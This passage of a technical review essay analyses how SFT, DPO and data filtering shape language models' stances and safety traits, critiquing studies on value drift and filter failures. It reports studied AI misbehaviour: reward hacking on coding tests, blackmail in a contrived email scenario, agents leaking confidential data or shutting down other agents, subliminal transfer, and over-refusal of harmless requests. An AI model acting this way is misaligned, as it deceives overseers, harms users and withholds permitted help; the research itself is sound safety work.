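| Climate action | +0.20, −0.18 | +0.01, −0.10 | +0.27, −0.24 |

"Minimal" fairly describes some of these numbers, but not all of them. SimPO raised support for immigration by 0.18, more than the 0.15 from SFT on Alpaca that the paper presents as evidence of SFT's influence. Neutrality fell in every case, so ordinary preference data made the models more likely to take a side.

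The comparison between stages also favours SFT. Its learning rate was twice DPO's and 40 times that of PPO and SimPO, and WildChat has about four times as many examples as either preference dataset. SFT also always came first, before the model had learned to answer questions, when any method might cause large changes.

### The value gap

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small drifts to a low "value gap," their term for the difference between the values expressed in the chosen and rejected answers. They had GPT-4o estimate the stance of both answers in each pair and measured the distance between the estimates. For most pairs in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, this distance was very small, and the answers differed mainly in length, tone and style. If both answers in a pair support immigration, DPO's opposite pushes on that stance largely cancel.

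But this distance has no direction. If half the pairs in a dataset preferred support to opposition and the other half preferred the reverse, the distance would be large, but training would have little overall effect on the model's stance. A small imbalance in one direction can matter more. Suppose 60% of chosen answers and 55% of rejected ones are supportive, the rest are neutral, and the answers differ in no other way. The ratio formula for DPO's ideal policy then implies that training at $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply the odds of a supportive answer by nearly 8. Real training usually stops well before that, but an imbalance like this could explain why neutrality fell on data with such a small distance.

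To test their diagnosis, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with a wide gap between the chosen and rejected answers. For each of 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote one answer in favour and one against. The supportive answer was the chosen one in one set of runs and the rejected one in the other. The table shows how far models that had already been through SFT on WildChat moved toward the preferred stance, averaged over the 11 topics from the figures in the paper's appendix.

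| Model | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3B | Support | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3, 3B | Oppose | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Qwen 3, 4B | Support | −0.02 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 3, 4B | Oppose | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.00 |

DPO raised the Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53 when the data favoured support, while SimPO raised it by 0.15 and PPO left it unchanged. When the data favoured opposition, DPO raised opposition by 0.46. (The paper's main text calls this a rise in support, but the appendix shows that support fell by 0.06.) So preference training can change a model's stances a great deal if the two responses in each pair take different stances.

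### How far the explanation holds

Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO strengthens a stance the SFT model already leans toward but only partly instils one it doesn't. The Qwen results fit this claim well, but the Llama results don't, because on 6 of the 11 topics that model moved further toward opposition than toward support.

Their explanation is that DPO's gradient is strongest when the reference model already gives the chosen answer a high probability. But DPO starts with the same weight on every pair. A simpler explanation is that DPO changes the odds of an answer relative to the reference model, and the same change in odds raises the probability of a rare stance by less. Multiplying the odds by 7.4 raises a stance at 30% by 46 points, to 76%, but raises one at 5% by only 23 points, to 28%.

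They also write that a smaller $\beta$ keeps DPO closer to the reference model, and report that varying $\beta$ confirmed this. But a smaller $\beta$ lets DPO's ideal policy move further from the reference model, because $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty for moving away. They describe the corresponding constant in PPO correctly. A short run might still show the pattern they report, since a larger $\beta$ makes the first updates larger, but optimizers such as Adam rescale updates and would cancel much of that effect.

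The ranking of the three algorithms is less reliable than it looks, because DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of the other two. PPO also considerably changed the models that had gone through SFT on Alpaca. When the data favoured opposition, PPO raised opposition by 0.36 on average and by as much as 0.54, while DPO raised it by 0.27 on average. The appendix gives identical drifts for the Llama and Qwen models in this setting, so at least one of the two tables must be wrong, but neither supports the idea that PPO always preserves what SFT taught.

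Some of the odder results may come from the labels. For the topic of family, the generated answers defended either non-traditional families or traditional ones, but GPT-4o labelled answers by whether they supported "family and relationship values". A defence of traditional marriage could easily count as support. Training the Llama model against non-traditional families raised its measured support by 0.18, almost as much as it raised opposition.

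The largest omission is an SFT run on the chosen synthetic answers alone. Without it, we can't tell how much of DPO's effect came from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers and how much came from training on thousands of new, strongly opinionated answers. The synthetic prompts were also all about the tested topics, while UltraFeedback covers a wide range of topics, so the datasets differed in more than the size of the gap between chosen and rejected answers.

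### The same answers under SFT and DPO

In a later study, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) come closer to the missing comparison. They trained models on multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, keeping only those on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. A language model rephrased each training question in 25 ways. In SFT, a share of the examples gave the Democratic answer and the rest gave the Republican one. In DPO, every pair contained both answers, and the Democratic answer was the chosen one in the same share of pairs.

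They first used SFT to produce 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, whose agreement with Democrats rather than Republicans ranged from 0% to 99%. They then tried to bring each version back to an even split. A second round of SFT worked from every starting point, using data with between 40% and 60% Democratic answers. DPO on evenly split data left the models close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed data in which a clear majority of answers favored the other party.

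The DPO loss predicts this result. If half the labels favour each answer, the loss is lowest when both answers have the same implicit reward, which they already do when training starts, so evenly split preferences should not change the model. The SFT loss does not compare the model with its starting point, so on evenly split answers it is lowest when the model gives each answer half the time, whatever its starting probabilities.

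The formula for DPO's ideal policy also shows how one-sided the labels must be. If the model starts by giving one group's answer with probability $a$, the share $q$ of labels that must favour the other group is

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the value used in these experiments, a model that gives the Democratic answer 90% of the time needs 55% of the labels to favour the Republican answer, and a model that gives it 99% of the time needs 61%. Runs that stop early would need a larger share.

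SFT replaces a model's existing stance with the data's, while DPO adjusts the existing stance, even when both train on the same answers. This would make SFT look like the stage that sets values in any pipeline where the preference data don't consistently favor one stance. It also means that a later round of SFT can overwrite an earlier one. But the comparison is limited because SFT's learning rate was 40 times DPO's, which made overwriting easier, and because choosing an option number is very different from explaining a view to a user.

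SFT also seemed to exaggerate the majority in its data. For unevenly split mixtures, the Llama model's agreement with the more common party after SFT exceeded that party's share of the data by 14 points on average. After SFT and then DPO, the excess was 18 points. Much of the excess after SFT comes from the scoring, which counts only the model's most probable option. A model that gave the majority's answer a 70% probability on every question would be scored as agreeing with the majority every time. When Liu, Xu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, the excess shrank most for SFT, but it didn't disappear.

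### Earlier values can survive underneath

Two models can express the same stance but differ in how easily it changes. Liu, Xu and colleagues compared models that had started differently but ended up agreeing with Democrats, and measured how many of their Democratic answers switched to Republican ones under various kinds of pressure.

Models trained in two stages were prompted to ignore their instructions and give the opposing answer. This switched 39% of the answers if the first stage had been neutral, but only 14% if it had been Democratic and 2% if it had been Republican. A clear preference in the first stage made models less likely to switch their answers when prompted, even when the second stage had reversed that preference.

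Changing the model's parameters gave a different result. When the researchers halved the change made by the final stage, 59% of answers switched in models that had started out Republican, compared with 1% in those that had been Democratic throughout. This is partly expected, since halving a reversal should undo some of it. But further training on just 40 Republican answers had a similar effect. In models trained in three stages, it switched 83% of answers in those that had started out Republican and 28% in those that had been Democratic throughout. Testing a finished model's stances wouldn't reveal this difference.

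Reinforcement learning made an existing leaning even harder to remove. After SFT, DPO and then GRPO, 4 of the 11 Llama versions did not reach an even split with any mixture used in the final stage.

### Safety behavior in finished models

Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Gemini's usual SFT and no other training. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares the resulting models with the production models, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

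The tests covered a wide range of conduct:

- how often the model made the wrong choice in an alignment dilemma, and how often it noticed that it was being tested;
- how often it refused harmless requests that looked harmful, and how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones;
- how often it cheated when asked to speed up a program against a timing script that it couldn't edit;
- how often various behaviors appeared in its answers to 50,000 anonymized prompts from real users.

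The SFT-only and production models had "remarkably similar" scores throughout, which the team had not expected. They conclude that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT together, and plan to focus more of their safety work on SFT. They call the post an informal update and warn that the finding may not apply to other model families or later versions of Gemini. They note that many of the behaviors flagged in the user prompts were probably false alarms.

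The experiment removes the later stages but doesn't separate SFT from pretraining. Similar average scores could also hide different answers to particular prompts. If an earlier Gemini model wrote or selected some of the answers in the SFT data, the new model could have learned the effects of that model's preference training by imitation, just as models trained on WildChat seem to have learned GPT-3.5's refusals. The later stages would then look unnecessary only because SFT had already copied their effects.

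Other developers use preference training to change this kind of behavior. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that learned which requests to refuse partly through DPO. Its developers first paired human-written refusals with the SFT model's answers. The SFT model assigned those refusals low probability, and training on them made it refuse too often and lose other abilities. The developers then used a system prompt to make the SFT model write the refusals, which avoided both problems. The report gives no scores for this comparison, but it shows that SFT had not fully taught the model which requests to refuse.

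Preference training can also change a model's behavior by accident, as it did with OLMo 3's sycophancy and in Razin and colleagues' experiment on refusals. So the Gemini result describes one developer's pipeline, in which the later stages happened not to change these scores.

### Training on one value at a time

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues trained models on single values, with SFT and with DPO. They drew 66 values from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, such as giving honest feedback on creative work or admitting a mistake without grovelling. For SFT, a language model wrote 5,000 answers for each value, instructed to put that value above everything else. For DPO, the researchers searched six existing preference datasets for pairs in which one answer clearly followed the value better, and found 4,000 pairs each for 49 of the values. They trained four base models from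 the Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 families, with about 7 to 32 billion parameters.

The score is the change after training as a share of the largest change possible in that direction. If a model follows a value in 60% of conflicts before training and 80% afterwards, it has made half the possible gain and scores 0.5. If it drops to 30%, it has made half the possible loss and scores −0.5. Both methods consistently moved models toward the value they were trained on.

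The SFT and DPO results can't be compared directly, because the two used different answers and started from different models. The DPO runs began with a round of SFT on examples chosen to be unrelated to the 66 values, so they do show that DPO can instil a value that SFT hasn't already taught. They also support the idea of the value gap, because the pairs came from ordinary datasets, including UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and only needed to be sorted.

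Training on one value also changed others. The similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted how much training on one affected the other (a correlation of 0.05), but the similarity between the model's internal activity when it followed each value was a better predictor (0.45). The researchers also used DPO to train one model on 64 sets of six values. They then inserted an answer that violated the values, as if the model had written it, and asked for more. Models trained on values with similar internal activity were more likely to return to their values afterwards.

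In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) report a smaller comparison that used the same learning rate for both methods. They trained an already post-trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to put less weight on power. On a scale from −1 to 1, DPO shifted the model in the intended direction by up to 0.125, and the shift was 0.109 at the end of training. The shift from SFT never exceeded 0.029 and ended slightly in the wrong direction. This result covers only one value in one model, but it goes against the idea that SFT is always the stronger influence.

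The disagreement about ordinary preference data depends partly on what counts as a value. Bhatia and colleagues found little difference in stance between most chosen and rejected answers in UltraFeedback. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues found that 93% of the UltraFeedback pairs they checked differed clearly on at least one of the 66 values on their list. With that many values, most pairs will differ on something, and the list includes avoiding padding and using the right number of caveats. But it also includes honesty under social pressure and respect for a user's own decisions. A dataset can therefore have almost no effect on the stance a model expresses on immigration and still affect whether it tells users what they want to hear.

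## Can filtering the data remove unwanted values?

Deleting unwanted answers from the training data stops a model from imitating them, but preference training can also make those answers less likely. The SFT data seem a natural place to look for examples to delete, since Google DeepMind traced most of Gemini's safety-relevant behavior to pretraining and SFT.

### Leaving an answer out and training against it

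Suppose the running example has a fifth answer, X, which is an insult. On ordinary training prompts, the model only gives A to D. But when a user keeps insisting that the model is wrong, it gives X half the time and A to D the other half, in their usual proportions. For simplicity, we assume that training on one kind of prompt doesn't affect answers to the other, and that SFT fits its data exactly.

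| Training | X's share when the user insists |
|---|---|
| SFT on ordinary prompts | 50% |
| SFT on ordinary prompts, after a filter for X | 50% |
| SFT that adds insistent prompts, all answered with D | 0% |
| DPO that adds insistent prompts, with D chosen over X | 16% |

The filter changes nothing, because the data contain no X to remove. DPO explicitly pushes X down. The last row assumes $\beta = 1$ and a final margin of 3, with D's score up by 1.5 and X's down by 1.5. More than half of the probability that X loses goes to A, B and C, which aren't in the preference pair. SFT removes X entirely in this example, so removing X doesn't require a negative weight, but someone has to supply a good answer to the right prompts.

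A filter can also remove X if the data contain insistent prompts and the filter keeps the other answers to them. Imitating those answers leaves no probability for X. However, SFT datasets often have only one answer per prompt, so deleting the answer deletes the prompt as well. If the filter removes every insistent prompt, a real network's response to such prompts depends on everything else in the data.

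### Swapping answers and dropping them

The Google DeepMind team tested this in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), another informal update. They chose three traits that Gemini 3 Flash shows after SFT:

- date confusion, or doubting that the year is really 2026, which they measured with 800 requests to summarize documents from that year;
- blackmail, in a contrived test where the model handles a company's email and finds compromising information;
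- negative emotion when a user repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong.

Researchers ran SFT on the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash, using 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data. They kept the prompts fixed and varied which teacher wrote the answers: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5, GLM 5.1, or the two models that had written Olmo's original answers. Date confusion and blackmail persisted with Gemini's answers but not with Olmo's original ones, so the teacher's answers were the main cause. Negative emotion fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's own prompts to Olmo's, and the choice of teacher made little difference.

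The team then looked for the answers responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the two answers mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for those prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce date confusion, and swapping the two sources removed it. But when the team dropped those prompts and kept Gemini's answers everywhere else, date confusion hardly changed. The team found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that led to role-play.

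Gemini's answers to these sets of prompts can't be necessary for the traits, since the traits survived when the answers were dropped, although Google DeepMind describes the sets of prompts as both sufficient and necessary. Swapping works because it adds answers that conflict with the trait, as D did in the example. Both the swapped and the dropped versions used ordinary SFT, so the experiment shows that dropping answers is a weak way to remove a trait, not that imitation is.

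Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, repeated the blackmail experiment with open models. Training NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super on answers from Gemma 4, which blackmails almost every time, raised Nemotron's blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the 4% of prompts that involved role-play left the rate at 26%. Keeping those prompts but replacing their answers with ones from a better-behaved model cut it to 8.7%.

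Conmy also trained a small Llama model on 20,000 answers from Qwen 3.5 9B, which often denies documented facts about subjects such as Tiananmen. A filter found only four China-related answers. Even when trained without them, the Llama model denied about 35% of such facts, compared with 1% before training. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers lowered the rate to about 5%.

These repairs require knowing which prompts to repair. That is easy for censorship, but the link between role-play and blackmail was not obvious in advance.

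### Seven explanations

Google DeepMind considers seven reasons why filters fail. The table gives the evidence from its experiments.

| Explanation | Date confusion and blackmail | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait slip past the filter | Possible | Possible |
| Subliminal learning: unrelated text carries the trait between models with the same starting point | Unlikely, because teacher and student had different starting points | Unlikely on Olmo's prompts, where the teacher hardly mattered |
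| The model learns that it is Gemini and acts as it expects Gemini to act | Unlikely in a simple form, because the three traits responded differently | Unlikely in a simple form |
| The remaining answers suggest the kind of assistant that would have the trait | Possible, with mild support | Possible |
| The prompts don't cover the situation, so the model falls back on pretraining | Not the main cause, because changing only the answers removed the trait | Possible |
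| Some prompts have a bad effect whatever the answers | Not the main cause, for the same reason | Possible for Gemini's own prompts |
| Pretraining fixes the trait, and no SFT data can change it | Ruled out, because Olmo's answers removed it | Pretraining seems to contribute, because Olmo's base model scored lower after the same SFT |

Two possible explanations remain for date confusion and blackmail: the data contains mild examples of them, or the remaining answers suggest a certain kind of assistant. The "mild support" for the second comes from mixing the two teachers' answers at random. Date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share of the answers, while blackmail needed only a small share to appear. But mild examples scattered through the data would also produce a gradual rise, so this result doesn't show which explanation is right.

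Conmy's experiments on negative emotion test two of the explanations more directly. The teacher was Gemma 3 27B, which becomes extremely distressed under repeated rejection, and the student was a base model from the Qwen family. A stricter filter removed twice as many answers as the original one but lowered the student's average score only from 0.68 to 0.63 out of 10. This is evidence against the explanation that mild examples pass on the trait, at least for examples that a judge can recognize. Removing every answer that mentioned Google or its models stopped the student from identifying as Gemma but didn't make it calmer, so its distress didn't come just from identifying as Gemma. The teacher mattered in these runs, unlike in Google DeepMind's, perhaps because Gemma 3 is such an extreme case.

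Rosser and Lee's *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* further supports the idea that training brings out a whole type of assistant. They studied seven behaviors in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, including bold formatting, a liberal lean and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behavior, they used several methods to rank 25,000 training examples by influence, removed the top 10% or 25% and trained again. Except for refusals, this rarely worked better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained anything like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% didn't make the model say it less. Training on coding problems alone brought out most of the same behaviors.

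Their explanation is that the model had already learned these behaviors before SFT, as parts of an assistant persona, and almost any SFT data would bring them out. If so, editing the data may not help either. When they stripped the bold markers from every training example, the model still used bold in just as many answers.

### Traits in answers that pass the filter

A filter can also fail because it judges only part of what the model imitates. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test. A system prompt urged the model to pass the tests even if that meant writing special code for the incorrect one, which counts as a hack. The researchers kept only honest solutions and trained the model on them without the system prompt. On new problems of the same kind, it then hacked significantly more often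 than before. When they left the system prompt in during training, the model hacked less often than before.

The filter checked the final code, but SFT also trained the model on the reasoning before it. Half of the kept solutions mentioned the tests in their reasoning, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. This could cause hacking even with every hack removed. Suppose a model hacks 50% of the time after reasoning about tests and 10% of the time after other reasoning. If it reasons about tests in 10% of its answers, it hacks 14% of the time. If the system prompt raises that share to 50%, then 36% of the answers left after discarding the hacks still reason about tests. A student that learns to reason about tests 36% of the time, but still hacks at the same rate after each kind of reasoning, will hack 24% of the time.

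Training for longer should also change what the model does after such reasoning, because every example of it in the data ends honestly. Models that already hack a lot may benefit from this immediately, since the same data reduced hacking in GPT-4.1, though by less than training with the system prompt left in. The dataset had only 146 solutions. Training on the code without the reasoning would have tested this explanation, but the researchers didn't do that.

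Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, found a similar problem in records of AI agents using tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 records, some of which included harmful actions such as shutting down another agent's process. In a test, training on these records raised the rate at which Llama 3.3 70B leaked confidential information from 4.6% to 24.9%. Removing the harmful actions before training made almost no difference (24.6%), while training on records that Gemini had written as harmless from the start led to a rate of 15.5%. So about half of the increase came from training on Gemini's records even when they were harmless, and filtering removed almost none of the other half. However, the test used only one scenario.

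Random variation can also hide what a filter does. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a model that audited 1,200 records removed only one, yet the average rate of destructive behavior across the three student models rose from 35.5% to 41.8%, and one student's rate rose from 8.8% to 27.8%. Removing one record probably didn't cause these increases, so differences of this size between single runs are weak evidence of a filter's effect.

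In the most extreme case, subliminal learning, a model told to love cats writes lists of numbers, a filter removes everything except the numbers, and a student trained on the lists starts to favor cats. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this effect is fragile. It depends on the size of the matrices used in LoRA, a method that saves compute by training small extra matrices instead of the whole network, and it disappears when the whole network is trained instead. In one test, training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher raised a Qwen model's mentions of wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%, but only to 12.9% when the system prompt from training was missing.

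Where the effect does occur, it is hard to block. *A balloon effect* (2026) fixed every number in the lists and let the teacher control only the commas, spacing and length. The students still differed depending on their teacher.

### When filtering works

Filters did much better in an earlier comparison. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch, using automatic scores for each sentence or line of code. The aims were to avoid offensive text, avoid revealing personal information and follow a style guide for Python. They compared ordinary imitation with five ways of using the scores:

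- Filtering removed documents with a low average score.
- Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression gave exponentially larger weights to better text.
- Unlikelihood training imitated the good text and made the tokens of bad text less likely.
- Conditional training imitated all the text but put a "good" or "bad" label before each sentence or line. After training, the model wrote from the "good" label.

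Conditional training performed best overall and lowered the average offensiveness score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering ranked first or second at avoiding unwanted content on every task, but on two of them it also reduced general ability the most. The two weighted regressions were only slightly better than imitation. Unlikelihood training greatly reduced offensive text but helped little on the other two tasks, so training against bad text was not reliably better than filtering it out.

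A model can learn from bad examples without giving them negative weights. Conditional training gives every example a positive weight but labels the text as good or bad, so the model still learns from the contrast between the two.

Filtering had several advantages here that it lacks in SFT. The models had no earlier training that could shape their behavior, the unwanted content was visible in the text, and the same scorer filtered the data and graded the results. Even the best method, conditional training, worked less well when it started late. On personal information, it scored 0.0013 when used from the start, 0.0018 when it began halfway through, and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth of training (lower is better).

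Rosser and Lee also got a filter to work when the unwanted behavior had a separate source. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the risky advice makes a model misbehave more broadly. A language-model judge found 97% of the bad examples, and removing everything it flagged cut misaligned answers from 18.7% to zero.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) compared removing text with adding it, at a much larger scale. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. The model trained on unfiltered data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI from the training data lowered this to 31%. Keeping that text and adding synthetic documents about AIs that behave well, which made up about 1% of the data, lowered it to 9%.

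They had written about 2,800 of these documents for each test question, so the model had effectively trained for the test. But on questions without matching documents, the rate still fell from 40% to 6%, while filtering lowered it to 22%. The advantage also lasted through SFT and DPO. After both, with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained with the added documents chose it 9% of the time.

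Another model was trained on extra documents about AIs that behave badly. After SFT and DPO, it was less misaligned than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may target a bad behavior more easily if the model has learned it clearly. That would be a reason not to filter too thoroughly before preference training.

### Where do the values come from?

Some people argue that imitation can pass values on but can't create them. Filtered cloning seems to support this, because its target depends only on how often the teacher gives each answer and how often the judge accepts it. Any values the student learns from the data must come from the teacher or the judge.

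The judge and the teacher may both depend on earlier preference training. A judge that accepts honest answers and rejects flattering ones expresses a preference, even if it never compares two answers directly. If the judge is a reward model, developers usually trained it on preference pairs. The teacher may have learned its behavior through reinforcement learning, and Google DeepMind notes that a behavior is easier to pass on once a teacher has it. Models trained on WildChat seem to have picked up GPT-3.5's refusals this way.

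This is a good reason not to treat SFT on another model's answers as free of preference training, but it doesn't show that values have to come from comparisons. A person can write an honest answer without seeing a dishonest one, and a judge can use a written principle to decide what to accept. The offensiveness scorer in Korbak and colleagues' experiments was trained on labels for individual comments. Even preference training gets its standard from elsewhere, which for DPO is whoever or whatever labelled the pairs.

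Tice and colleagues show that text can shape a model's choices before any preference training. But their results aren't a clean example of a model learning values without preference comparisons, because post-trained models such as GPT-5 Mini wrote the documents. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test questions and both possible actions. A cleaner test would use documents and demonstrations written by people, with no trained model selecting or scoring them.

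### Does preference training remove what filters leave behind?

None of these filtering studies used preference pairs to train against a trait that had survived a filter, and Conmy leaves open how easily further training could remove such traits.

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) ran the closest experiment in *Gemma Needs Help*, whose test of distress under repeated rejection is the basis for Google DeepMind's measure of negative emotion. They tried to make Gemma 3 27B calmer with SFT on calm conversations. To collect these, they added reassurance to the prompts and kept only conversations in which every answer scored 0 or 1 out of 10 for frustration. They then removed the reassurance and trained the model on 650 of these conversations, mixed with 500 general examples. This did not reduce the model's distress, even on the kind of puzzle it had trained on. But DPO on only 280 pairs, each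 with a calm answer chosen over a frustrated one, cut the share of highly frustrated answers from 35% to 0.3%, and it also worked on other kinds of question.

In the coding experiment, the influence of a hidden prompt that encouraged hacking got through the filter, but here a hidden prompt that encouraged calm had no such effect. Part of the reason may be that Gemma's answers on one test were almost twice as long after SFT, which gave it more room to express distress. SFT also used twice the learning rate and twice as many passes through the data as DPO, and Soligo and colleagues didn't run it on the 280 chosen answers alone. The result is good evidence that DPO can remove this trait, but weaker evidence that imitation can't.

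DPO didn't completely remove the trait either. When the researchers had the model continue answers that already expressed extreme distress, 38% of the continuations still expressed high frustration. They also checked whether the model had only learned to hide its distress, and found that internal signs of negative emotion had fallen too.

Researchers could test this directly on Conmy's filtered Qwen student, which picked up its negative emotion from Gemma 3 27B, the same model in which DPO reduced it. They could train one copy on the 280 pairs and another on only the chosen answers, then compare them.

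Preference data can also introduce unwanted traits. Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* describes harmful requests that come with a formatting instruction, such as a request to write false information about a competitor in no more than 50 words. OLMo 2 7B refused these after SFT but complied after DPO. Without the formatting instruction, both versions refused.
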